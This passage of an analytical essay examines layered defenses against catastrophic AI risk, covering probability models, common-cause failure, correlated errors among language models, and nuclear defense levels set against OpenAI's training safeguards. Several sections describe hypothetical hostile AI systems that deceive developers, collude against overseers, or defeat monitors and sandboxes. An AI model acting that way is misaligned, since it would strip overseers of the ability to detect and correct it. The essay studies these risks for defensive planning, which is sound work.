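where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

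Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05 (invented numbers). Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one factor halves p, to one in two thousand.

Taking one percentage point off c lowers p by 0.0001, but taking one point off e lowers it by 0.0002, because e is smaller and a point is a larger share of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes, and to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor target. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, a global catastrophe is almost certain whatever anyone does, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies, and nothing on response.

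The advice to fund all three layers follows from diminishing returns. In another invented case, the first halving costs $10 million for c (prevention), $15 million for e (resilience) and $25 million for g (response), and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. A planner who always buys the cheapest halving would spend the first $10 million on prevention, the next $15 million on resilience and the next $20 million on prevention again. They would fund response only once the budget reached $70 million. The paper accordingly concludes that defending in depth tends to be best only if the total budget is fairly large.

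Equal relative reductions therefore have equal value, but they may differ greatly in cost, which the formula leaves out. Planners can estimate the costs for familiar hazards from experience. Nobody has such experience with a global catastrophe caused by AI, so a government could accept the whole argument and still have little idea how to divide its money.

Another objection concerns what the formula counts. It measures extinction only, and most people also care about disasters that humanity would survive. With the numbers from the first example, the three halvings look alike only in the last column:

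| | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Prevention halves c | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Response halves g | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Resilience halves e | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

Better prevention makes every kind of catastrophe less likely, while resilience in this narrow sense helps only after a global catastrophe has happened. Anyone who gives weight to disasters short of extinction should lean toward prevention, and toward response over resilience, unless resilience is much cheaper. This doesn't refute the paper, which is about reducing extinction risk, but it limits how far a government with broader duties should follow its advice.

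### When one AI system drives all three stages

The EA Forum's *Defense in depth*, a short summary of the paper, limits the halving rule to threats that interact multiplicatively. But the product itself is correct for any risk that has to pass through the three stages, whether or not the layers are independent, because g and e are conditional probabilities. The result can still be wrong if people put the wrong numbers into it.

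A planner might estimate g and e from experience with epidemics and earthquakes, but a hostile AI system, unlike those, might try to defeat the people responding to it. If it had deceived its developers and broken into outside computers to start a catastrophe, the same skills could help it disrupt emergency communications and later find the people who had hidden. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several layers fail for one shared reason. If g and e both rise to 0.8, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, 64 times the earlier figure, although the chance of a catastrophe starting hasn't changed.

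Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a deliberate agent may get through the resilience layer more easily because it can anticipate survival plans. They also say that they did not analyze interactions between layers, and give the example of a pandemic in which traffic restrictions slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

Halving c still halves the total, from 0.064 to 0.032, but g and e are harder to halve when they are high, by the paper's reasoning, and this favors prevention over the other layers. Some measures might also lower both g and e. If keeping AI systems away from critical machinery cut each from 0.8 to 0.4, the total would fall from 0.064 to 0.016. A planner who counted the measure's effect on only one layer would expect a total of 0.032 and miss a third of the benefit.

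Researchers disagree about whether values as high as 0.8 are plausible. Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team didn't rule out extinction by disease or by extremely potent greenhouse gases, but concluded that an AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed.

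The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system would only need to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once an AI system has control, the Observatory argues, it can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

If that is right, Vermeer's survivors offer less protection than they seem to, because e would depend more on the system's goals for the people it controlled than on how widely they were scattered. But the Dutch example supports only the first half of the argument, that a small force can win control of a country. The occupiers did not kill the whole population, and they lost control five years later to outside armies. The reply holds only if a hostile AI system would face no such armies.

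People might also lose control to AI systems without any disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a staged sequence much like the 2020 one, but adds a separate route in which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose meaningful influence and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. In the 2020 scheme, this would come closest to a capability risk, and only if it eventually led to extinction. A government that waited for a catastrophe to visibly start before responding could wait too long, because there might never be a visible start.

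### Societal resilience to AI

Later writers on societal resilience to AI mostly use "resilience" more broadly. Bengio and colleagues define it in the 2026 international report as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and describe it as another layer of defense in depth. Their examples include screening of DNA synthesis, protocols for responding to cyberattacks, and media literacy programs. By the 2020 definitions, DNA screening is prevention and the cyberattack protocols are response. None of the examples is meant to help a few survivors rebuild. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

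*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains why society might need protections outside AI companies. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build dangerous models, controls on developing and releasing them address less of the danger.

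Bernardi and colleagues sort society's options once an AI capability has spread into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the results. A company facing emails that trick employees into giving away secrets could make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful. To counter a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, they suggest limits on automation in high-stakes roles, mandatory human oversight, and agencies with the power to remove a harmful system from a post it already holds. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing adaptations and checking whether they work, and warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can handle them.

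The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measurable indicators for such capacities, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents and companies' contributions. The 2025 framework also identifies a tension between preserving existing institutions and changing them. For example, a society that restored its old computer networks after an AI-enabled attack would have coped well but may be just as exposed to the next one.

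By 2026, several publications treated AI incidents as something to expect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that frontier AI will probably cause some incidents and wider harm even with safeguards, and notes gaps in how organizations implement incident response. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case to governments that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption.

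In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses the cases closest to the hostile system in the worked example. He separates cases in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that preparation can make it possible in some of the latter. Among other measures, he proposes that humans keep physical control over shutting down large power systems, so that no cyberattack can prevent a shutdown.

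Gruetzemacher also describes an interaction that the 2020 analysis left out. Stopping a hostile system might require shutting down networks or power, which could itself cause a catastrophe. Officials who expect that may hesitate until it is too late. They can act sooner if their country has secured its food, medicine and backup power. Money spent on surviving a shutdown would therefore strengthen response as well as resilience.

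### "Latent" harm and the place of organizations

The 2020 paper uses the word "latent" differently from Reason, who is not in its references. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk latent when many people create it without knowing. Their examples are asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realized that it made people ill, and fossil fuels, which people burned on a large scale for decades before learning how this affected the climate. Both senses involve harm that stays hidden for a long time, but asbestos is a hazard, while Reason's latent condition is a weakness in the system that is supposed to control a hazard. A single manager can create such a condition, and can know exactly what the decision will weaken.

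The underlying risk factors that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss are a closer match to Reason's idea. These factors may never cause extinction themselves, but they weaken the defenses against many risks. A regional war, for example, could damage the international cooperation that prevention and response both need, and growing dependence between countries could slowly weaken resilience without any conspicuous event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that reducing such factors might do more good than dividing a budget between layers, but they leave the question open. Like Reason's resident pathogens, these weaknesses are present before the accident, and one of them can contribute to many different accidents.

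The paper's example is the runway collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the crowding kept aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. The paper thus attributes the failure of a layer to an outside event. It doesn't examine what any airline or airport authority had decided beforehand, although the study it cites for the accident is by Karl Weick, a scholar of organizations.

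In their policy advice, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend research on high-reliability organizations, observe that fear of blame can lead people to hide risks, and write that organizations must be set up so that warnings of newly discovered risks reach decision-makers. The paper's classes don't cover these organizational factors, because they are based on how many people caused the harm and what those people knew and wanted.

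A hypothetical case from Hendrycks and colleagues is a good test of the 2020 scheme. In it, an AI company's executives twice overrule their chief risk officer, and terrorists later use the company's model. The scheme would classify this as a malicious risk because the terrorists intended the harm, regardless of what the executives decided. The 2020 paper's main advice for preventing malicious risks is to combat extremism. Its advice about warnings would not have helped, because the officer's warning reached the decision-makers both times.

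## How much safety extra layers add: independence and shared causes of failure

How much protection an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the existing layers. Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. The probability that several independent layers all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities.

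*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares one safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten are independent, they all fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If each fails exactly when the others do, they all fail together 1 time in 10, and a developer would be safer with the single technique.

### The beta factor

Real safeguards usually lie between these extremes, because some causes of failure are shared and others are not. In 2011, for example, one tsunami knocked out emergency power at several of the Fukushima reactors. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, mentions a smaller case in its handbook for risk analysts. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, some emergency feedwater pumps were electric and others were powered by steam turbines, so a loss of electricity would not stop them all. But both kinds needed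 packing to seal them, and in 1998 the packing failed in both.

The simplest way to put shared causes into a calculation is the beta-factor model. Suppose a system has n layers, and each fails with probability q when people need it. The model assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables every layer at once, while the rest affect one layer at a time. The probability that the whole system fails is then about

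((1 − β)q)^n + βq

The first term covers cases where all the layers fail separately, and the second covers failures from a shared cause. The table shows the results for layers that each fail 1 time in 10.

| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
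| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

With β at 0.1, five layers fail together about 1 time in 100, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second layer provides most of the reduction in risk, the third adds a little, and further layers add almost nothing, because the probability that all the layers fail cannot drop below βq. A developer with three such layers could cut the risk from 0.0107 to 0.0100 by adding two more, or to 0.0059 by halving β. These figures leave out any carelessness that extra layers may encourage in the people who rely on them.

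The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause disables either every component in a group or none, whereas a real one might disable two pumps out of three. The NRC therefore uses a finer method, the alpha-factor model, which uses past failures to estimate how often one, two or more components in a group fail at once. This takes a lot of data. The NRC's database holds 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. A preliminary review found that only about 10 percent of them involved similar components in different reactors at the same site, so analysts following the handbook assume a much weaker link between reactors than within one.

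AI safeguards are too new to have a record like this, so any β for them is a guess. The NRC's handbook says that the beta-factor model can be useful even when data on common causes are scarce. For AI, the model is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on that guess. Someone who claims that five layers make a disaster a 1-in-100,000 event is also assuming that β is close to zero.

### A developer in a hurry

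The beta factor gives the size of a shared cause but doesn't identify it. In a second invented example, the shared cause is an AI developer's schedule. The developer has three layers of safety: tests for dangerous capabilities, a filter on the model's outputs, and staff who review alerts. Each layer normally fails with probability 0.05. But the developer is rushed 10 percent of the time, and the probability then rises to 0.5 for each layer because testers skip cases, engineers postpone updates to the filter, and reviewers fall behind.

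| | Rushed (10% of the time) | Not rushed (90% of the time) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular layer fails | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| All three layers fail | 0.125 | 0.000125 | 0.0126 |

Someone who knew only the overall rate for one layer, 0.095, and assumed independence would cube it and get 0.00086. The true figure is about 15 times higher. Someone who measured the layers only in quiet periods would predict 0.000125, about a hundredth of the true figure.

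The schedule, which someone set before any hazard arose, weakens all three layers at once. The layers share no components, so inspecting them would reveal no connection, and within a rushed week they fail independently of each other. The schedule is one of Reason's latent conditions, and the calculation represents this condition as a hidden state that raises several failure probabilities together. In the example, 99 percent of the cases in which all three layers fail occur in rushed periods, but a record of how each layer failed would not show this pattern.

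The same example can be used to compare remedies. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind halves the chance of total failure, to 0.0063, whereas the developer would expect a tenfold reduction if the layers failed independently. Halving the time spent in a rush has about the same effect as the fourth layer, and ending the rush altogether cuts the chance of total failure a hundredfold. If the developer instead hands one of the three layers to people whom the rush doesn't affect, so that this layer always fails 5 percent of the time, the chance of total failure drops to 0.0014, about a ninth of the original.

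These results depend on how much a rush weakens each layer. If the failure probability rose only to 0.2 during a rush, total failure would be about 3 times as likely as if the layers failed independently, rather than 15 times. Nobody has published such figures for an AI company, and a company might find them hard to measure, since a rushed team has little time to study its own mistakes.

Nuclear analysts already use common-cause failure to account for organizational factors. The NRC handbook calls it the main way current risk models can assess the influence of these factors, however roughly, and says the only other way is human error analysis. When inspectors trace a failed component to a deficiency in how the plant works, NRC analysts adjust the probability that the same deficiency could have disabled all the components that do the same job. They give the plant no credit if later tests show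 that the other components work. A shared weakness would cause a joint failure only rarely, so most such tests would succeed even if the weakness were real.

The nuclear industry has been less successful at linking shared failures to specific kinds of organizational weakness. Researchers calculated separate factors for different causes, but the handbook generally advises against using them. The failure records sort causes into groups such as "component" or "environment", which often don't match the deficiencies that inspectors find. For instance, an instrument may drift out of adjustment because maintenance was late, and a part may wear out because it was poorly designed. In Reason's terms, the records often give more detail about how a defense failed than about why it failed.

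### Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Designers sometimes try to get independence by giving the same job to separate people. This works well enough for parts that wear out, because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this does not automatically work for software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

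In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. They assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

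*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

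Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

Copying doesn't seem to explain the joint failures, because many of them involved programs from both universities. Some students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer remembered only one of those two angles. Four others compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When the researchers asked the students which parts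 of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in completely different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed them. The programmers had worked separately, but they all faced the same difficult problem. The designers of several AI safeguards are in a similar position if the same unusual situation is hard for all of them.

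The critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, argued that stricter development methods would have removed most of the faults. Another possible objection is that most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson answered the criticism about methods by citing a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The NASA programmers had used a method close to the one the critics favored, and their programs also failed the test of independence. In 2005, Lyu, one of the former students, still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

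Redundancy improved reliability in both experiments. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a vote among three failed about 4 times in 100,000, an improvement of more than 15 times. Based on the failure rates in their original paper, the vote would have failed about once in a million if the programs had failed independently, so the actual rate was more than 30 times higher. In the NASA study, voting reduced the failure rate from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000.

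A majority vote among three programs fails when two are wrong, but a hazard gets through three barriers only when all three fail. Layers of defense can therefore tolerate more correlation between their failures than a vote can, as long as each layer can stop the hazard alone.

Testing is a poor way to prove that layers are independent when they rarely fail. If two independent layers each fail once in a thousand cases, a tester would have to run about a million cases on average to see one joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft and other life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. A claim that several AI safeguards will together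 prevent a one-in-a-million catastrophe faces the same problem, and is even harder to support because the models keep changing.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers can also use one model to check another's work. Both approaches help less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

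Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected from random guessing |
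|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

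Random guessing is a low baseline, since a good exam question has at least one wrong answer that looks right. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty exams. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, in some cases because of a flaw in the test rather than in the models. Flawed questions could help explain why the best models agree so much on errors, because as models improve, these questions make up a larger share of those they still get "wrong".

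Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The safety added by a second monitor depends instead on how often it misses a danger that the first has missed. High agreement on wrong answers suggests that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't give this probability.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on exam questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. However, all 15 failed on only 1.6 percent of the questions.

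How good either result looks depends on how someone would use the models. If 15 models could each veto a dangerous action and were as good at spotting danger as at answering these questions, only 1.6 percent of dangerous actions would get past all of them, compared with 9.5 percent for the best model alone. The developer would also get more false alarms, since any one mistaken veto would block a harmless action. But 1.6 percent is far higher than the rate would be if the models' errors were independent. In that case, even if every model except the best had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have been wrong together on only about 6 questions in a million.

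Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. The effect was stronger when the judge and the model came from the same company. A developer who checks a model with a closely related one is therefore likely to get the weakest check where the model is wrong. None of these studies tested working AI safeguards, so they can only suggest how large the effect would be in such safeguards.

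### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, who wrote *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the question of shared failure to techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They had no failure data to work with, so they reasoned about which conditions could defeat which technique. They chose seven techniques:

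- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior more common.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI model gives some or all of the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will learn to do better than its supervisor.
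- Debate: AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: engineers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, training passes their combined skill on to a stronger system, and the process repeats.

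There are also seven conditions that might defeat them. People may refuse to pay the safety tax, the cost in money, time or performance of making a system safe. Capabilities may become extreme or grow in sudden jumps. Systems may learn early in training to fake good behavior (deception), or may cooperate against the people overseeing them (collusion). Training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in many other areas (emergent misalignment). Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as doing it. A system may also behave well in training but generalize dangerously to new situations.

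In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, and an asterisk marks a cell that conflicts with their discussion of the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
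| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. According to this table, adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization to RLHF covers no condition that RLHF alone leaves uncovered. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalization is the only condition marked "yes" for both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they note that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

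The table and the text in Dung and Mai's paper disagree about iterated amplification. According to the table, it is vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion. The text says that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both, and the paper's conclusions also omit iterated amplification from the techniques that withstand early deception. If the text is right, iterated amplification is vulnerable to four conditions instead of two. The paper describes it and Scientist AI as having the fewest failure modes, but that description would then fit representation engineering better than iterated amplification. This would change the paper's advice little, because Dung and Mai already considered Scientist AI more practical than iterated amplification. The text also calls extreme capability growth a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear.

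A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. So each condition, like the rush in the earlier example, raises the failure probability of several layers at once, and an additional layer may still help somewhat. The number of marks doesn't show how much, because the table doesn't give how likely each condition is or how badly it weakens each technique. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

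Their practical advice doesn't depend on the details of the table. They argue that developers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons than their existing techniques to a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose an existing layer fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a layer that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first one does, lowers the joint failure rate to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 3 percent. Some combinations may be impossible, however. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behavior in the same process, while the common methods add good behavior after the model has learned most of its abilities.

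Of the seven conditions, the safety tax depends most directly on managers' decisions. Dung and Mai mostly set aside organizational and social factors to keep the analysis focused, so their table has no column for rushed work or understaffing at a company. Either problem could weaken every technique in the table, including techniques that share no technical weakness.

### Adversaries who look for the holes

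All these calculations assume that hazards arrive by chance. Critics of the Swiss cheese model in AI safety object that an intelligent adversary, whether a person or an AI system, will look for the holes and may get through every layer even when a random hazard almost never would.

The objection is correct that average failure rates leave out an adversary's ability to try repeatedly and choose when to try. Suppose a set of layers stops all but 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Someone who makes one such request by accident has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, but an adversary who makes 1,000 independent attempts with the same odds has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the example of the rushed developer, all three layers fail together 1.3 percent of the time on average but 12.5 percent of the time during a rush, so an adversary who could recognize a rush would be almost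 ten times as likely to get through as the average suggests.

An AI system could be an especially difficult adversary because some of the layers may also be AI systems. In both the deception and collusion cases in Dung and Mai's table, the AI system acts to make the layers fail together. In the beta-factor model, β would then approach 1, and five layers would give little more protection than one.

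Defenders of layered safety reply that real adversaries have limits. They may have time for only a few attempts, know little about some of the layers, or make mistakes. If better layers cut the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds about 1 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. On this view, an AI system can be capable enough to do serious harm but not capable enough to defeat several different defenses at once, and layers are worth having while systems stay in that range. Nobody knows how wide the range is. The reply is therefore strongest for today's misuse by people of modest skill and weakest for a system much more capable than its overseers.

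Detection matters as much as the strength of the barriers, because it limits how many attempts an adversary gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of alerting staff, who then shut the adversary out permanently. Even an adversary willing to keep trying indefinitely would succeed only about 1 percent of the time. This estimate is somewhat low, because a capable adversary would learn from failed attempts. It also assumes that someone reads the alerts. If an overworked team noticed only 1 percent of failed attempts, the adversary's chance of success would rise to about 9 percent, even though the barriers were just as strong.

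## The five levels of nuclear defense compared with AI safeguards

Nuclear engineers plan separately for failures of physical barriers and failures of response, such as an alert that nobody reads. They put barriers around the radioactive fuel and sort the measures that keep those barriers intact into five levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the standard description, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). It is known as INSAG-10 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the expert panel that wrote it and advises the agency's director general. *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), the agency's updated method for checking a plant's defenses, still uses the five levels.

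### One coolant pipe and five levels

A single pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor core can illustrate all five levels.

- Level 1 is the prevention of abnormal operation. Designers choose proven materials, make the pipe stronger than they expect it to need to be, and plan its maintenance.
- Level 2 is the detection and control of abnormal operation. Inspectors look for cracks, and automatic systems keep the coolant's pressure and temperature within limits.
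- Level 3 is the control of design-basis accidents, which are accidents that the designers planned for. If the pipe breaks, emergency cooling starts automatically.
- Level 4 is the management of severe accidents, which are worse than the safety systems can handle. If emergency cooling fails, operators may pump in water from any source they can find, or release pressure from the containment building through filters.
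- Level 5 is the emergency response outside the plant. If a lot of radioactive material escapes, the authorities measure people's exposure, tell them to take shelter or leave, and restrict local food.

Engineers began with roughly the first three levels. They added accident management and emergency response after studying severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chernobyl then drew more attention to emergency planning for the area around the plant.

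The physical barriers are separate from the levels. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment. The first four levels protect these barriers, and the fifth applies when they have failed. The IAEA's advisers explain that a series of barriers alone could not give enough assurance of safety, because nothing would protect the barriers themselves.

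Anyone who only counts barriers can therefore overestimate a defense. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about protecting nuclear sites from intruders. Barriers there help detect or slow intruders, which is useful only if guards respond. Because all the barriers depend on that response, the paper does not count them as independent layers.

INSAG-10 also sets rules that apply across the levels. A plant may not keep running without one element of its defenses just because it has several others, and its owner may not use plans for severe accidents to excuse poor design at earlier levels. Every level also requires cautious assumptions, quality assurance and a strong safety culture. Hendrycks and colleagues drew safety culture as one of five slices of cheese, but INSAG-10 makes it a condition for all five levels to work, which is closer to Reason's explanation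 of where holes come from.

### AI safeguards beside the five levels

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* compares nuclear and AI safety and recommends three nuclear principles to AI developers: layers should be independent, differ in design and have backups. However, it advises them against copying the nuclear scheme directly and prefers cybersecurity as a model.

The nuclear levels can also be compared with a specific, more recent proposal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured,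 defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defense. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for getting high scores through unintended shortcuts, and should have both AI agents and people check the training data.

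For containment, developers should run models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and repeatedly use partly trained versions of the models to attack the sandboxes. For monitoring, a live system should catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run.

OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which also helps keep prevention and detection independent. If graders saw the reasoning, training meant to prevent bad behavior might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss the misbehavior.

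The table pairs AI safeguards with the nuclear levels based on each level's purpose. The pairings are an interpretation, and neither the nuclear advisers nor OpenAI made them.

| Nuclear level | Reactor example | AI safeguard with a similar purpose | In OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Strong pipes, proven materials | Training methods and data that discourage harmful behavior | Data checks; graders that penalize models for exploiting their tests |
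| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Inspections, automatic limits on coolant pressure | Monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions | Live monitoring; alerts to a person on call |
| 3. Control design-basis accidents | Emergency cooling after a pipe breaks | Engineered limits on what a model can reach; automatic shutdown | Sandboxes; automatic pause of a training run |
| 4. Manage severe accidents | Water from any available source, filtered venting | Plans for loss of control, such as Gruetzemacher's proposal that humans keep physical control over shutting down power systems | Empty |
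| 5. Respond outside the site | Shelter, evacuation, food restrictions | Public emergency response, such as protocols for cyberattacks | Empty |

The sandbox doesn't fit the table well because it is a barrier, and the levels describe measures that protect barriers. It appears at Level 3 because it limits the damage when a model misbehaves. Developers' attacks on their own sandbox belong at Level 2 because they are a form of inspection.

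Two levels are empty in the guidelines as The Indian Express describes them. The guidelines do include tamper-proof records of what agents did, and OpenAI's proposal has a section on investigating incidents. Such records and investigations help people learn from an accident but would do little to stop one in progress. Nuclear engineers added the same two levels last.

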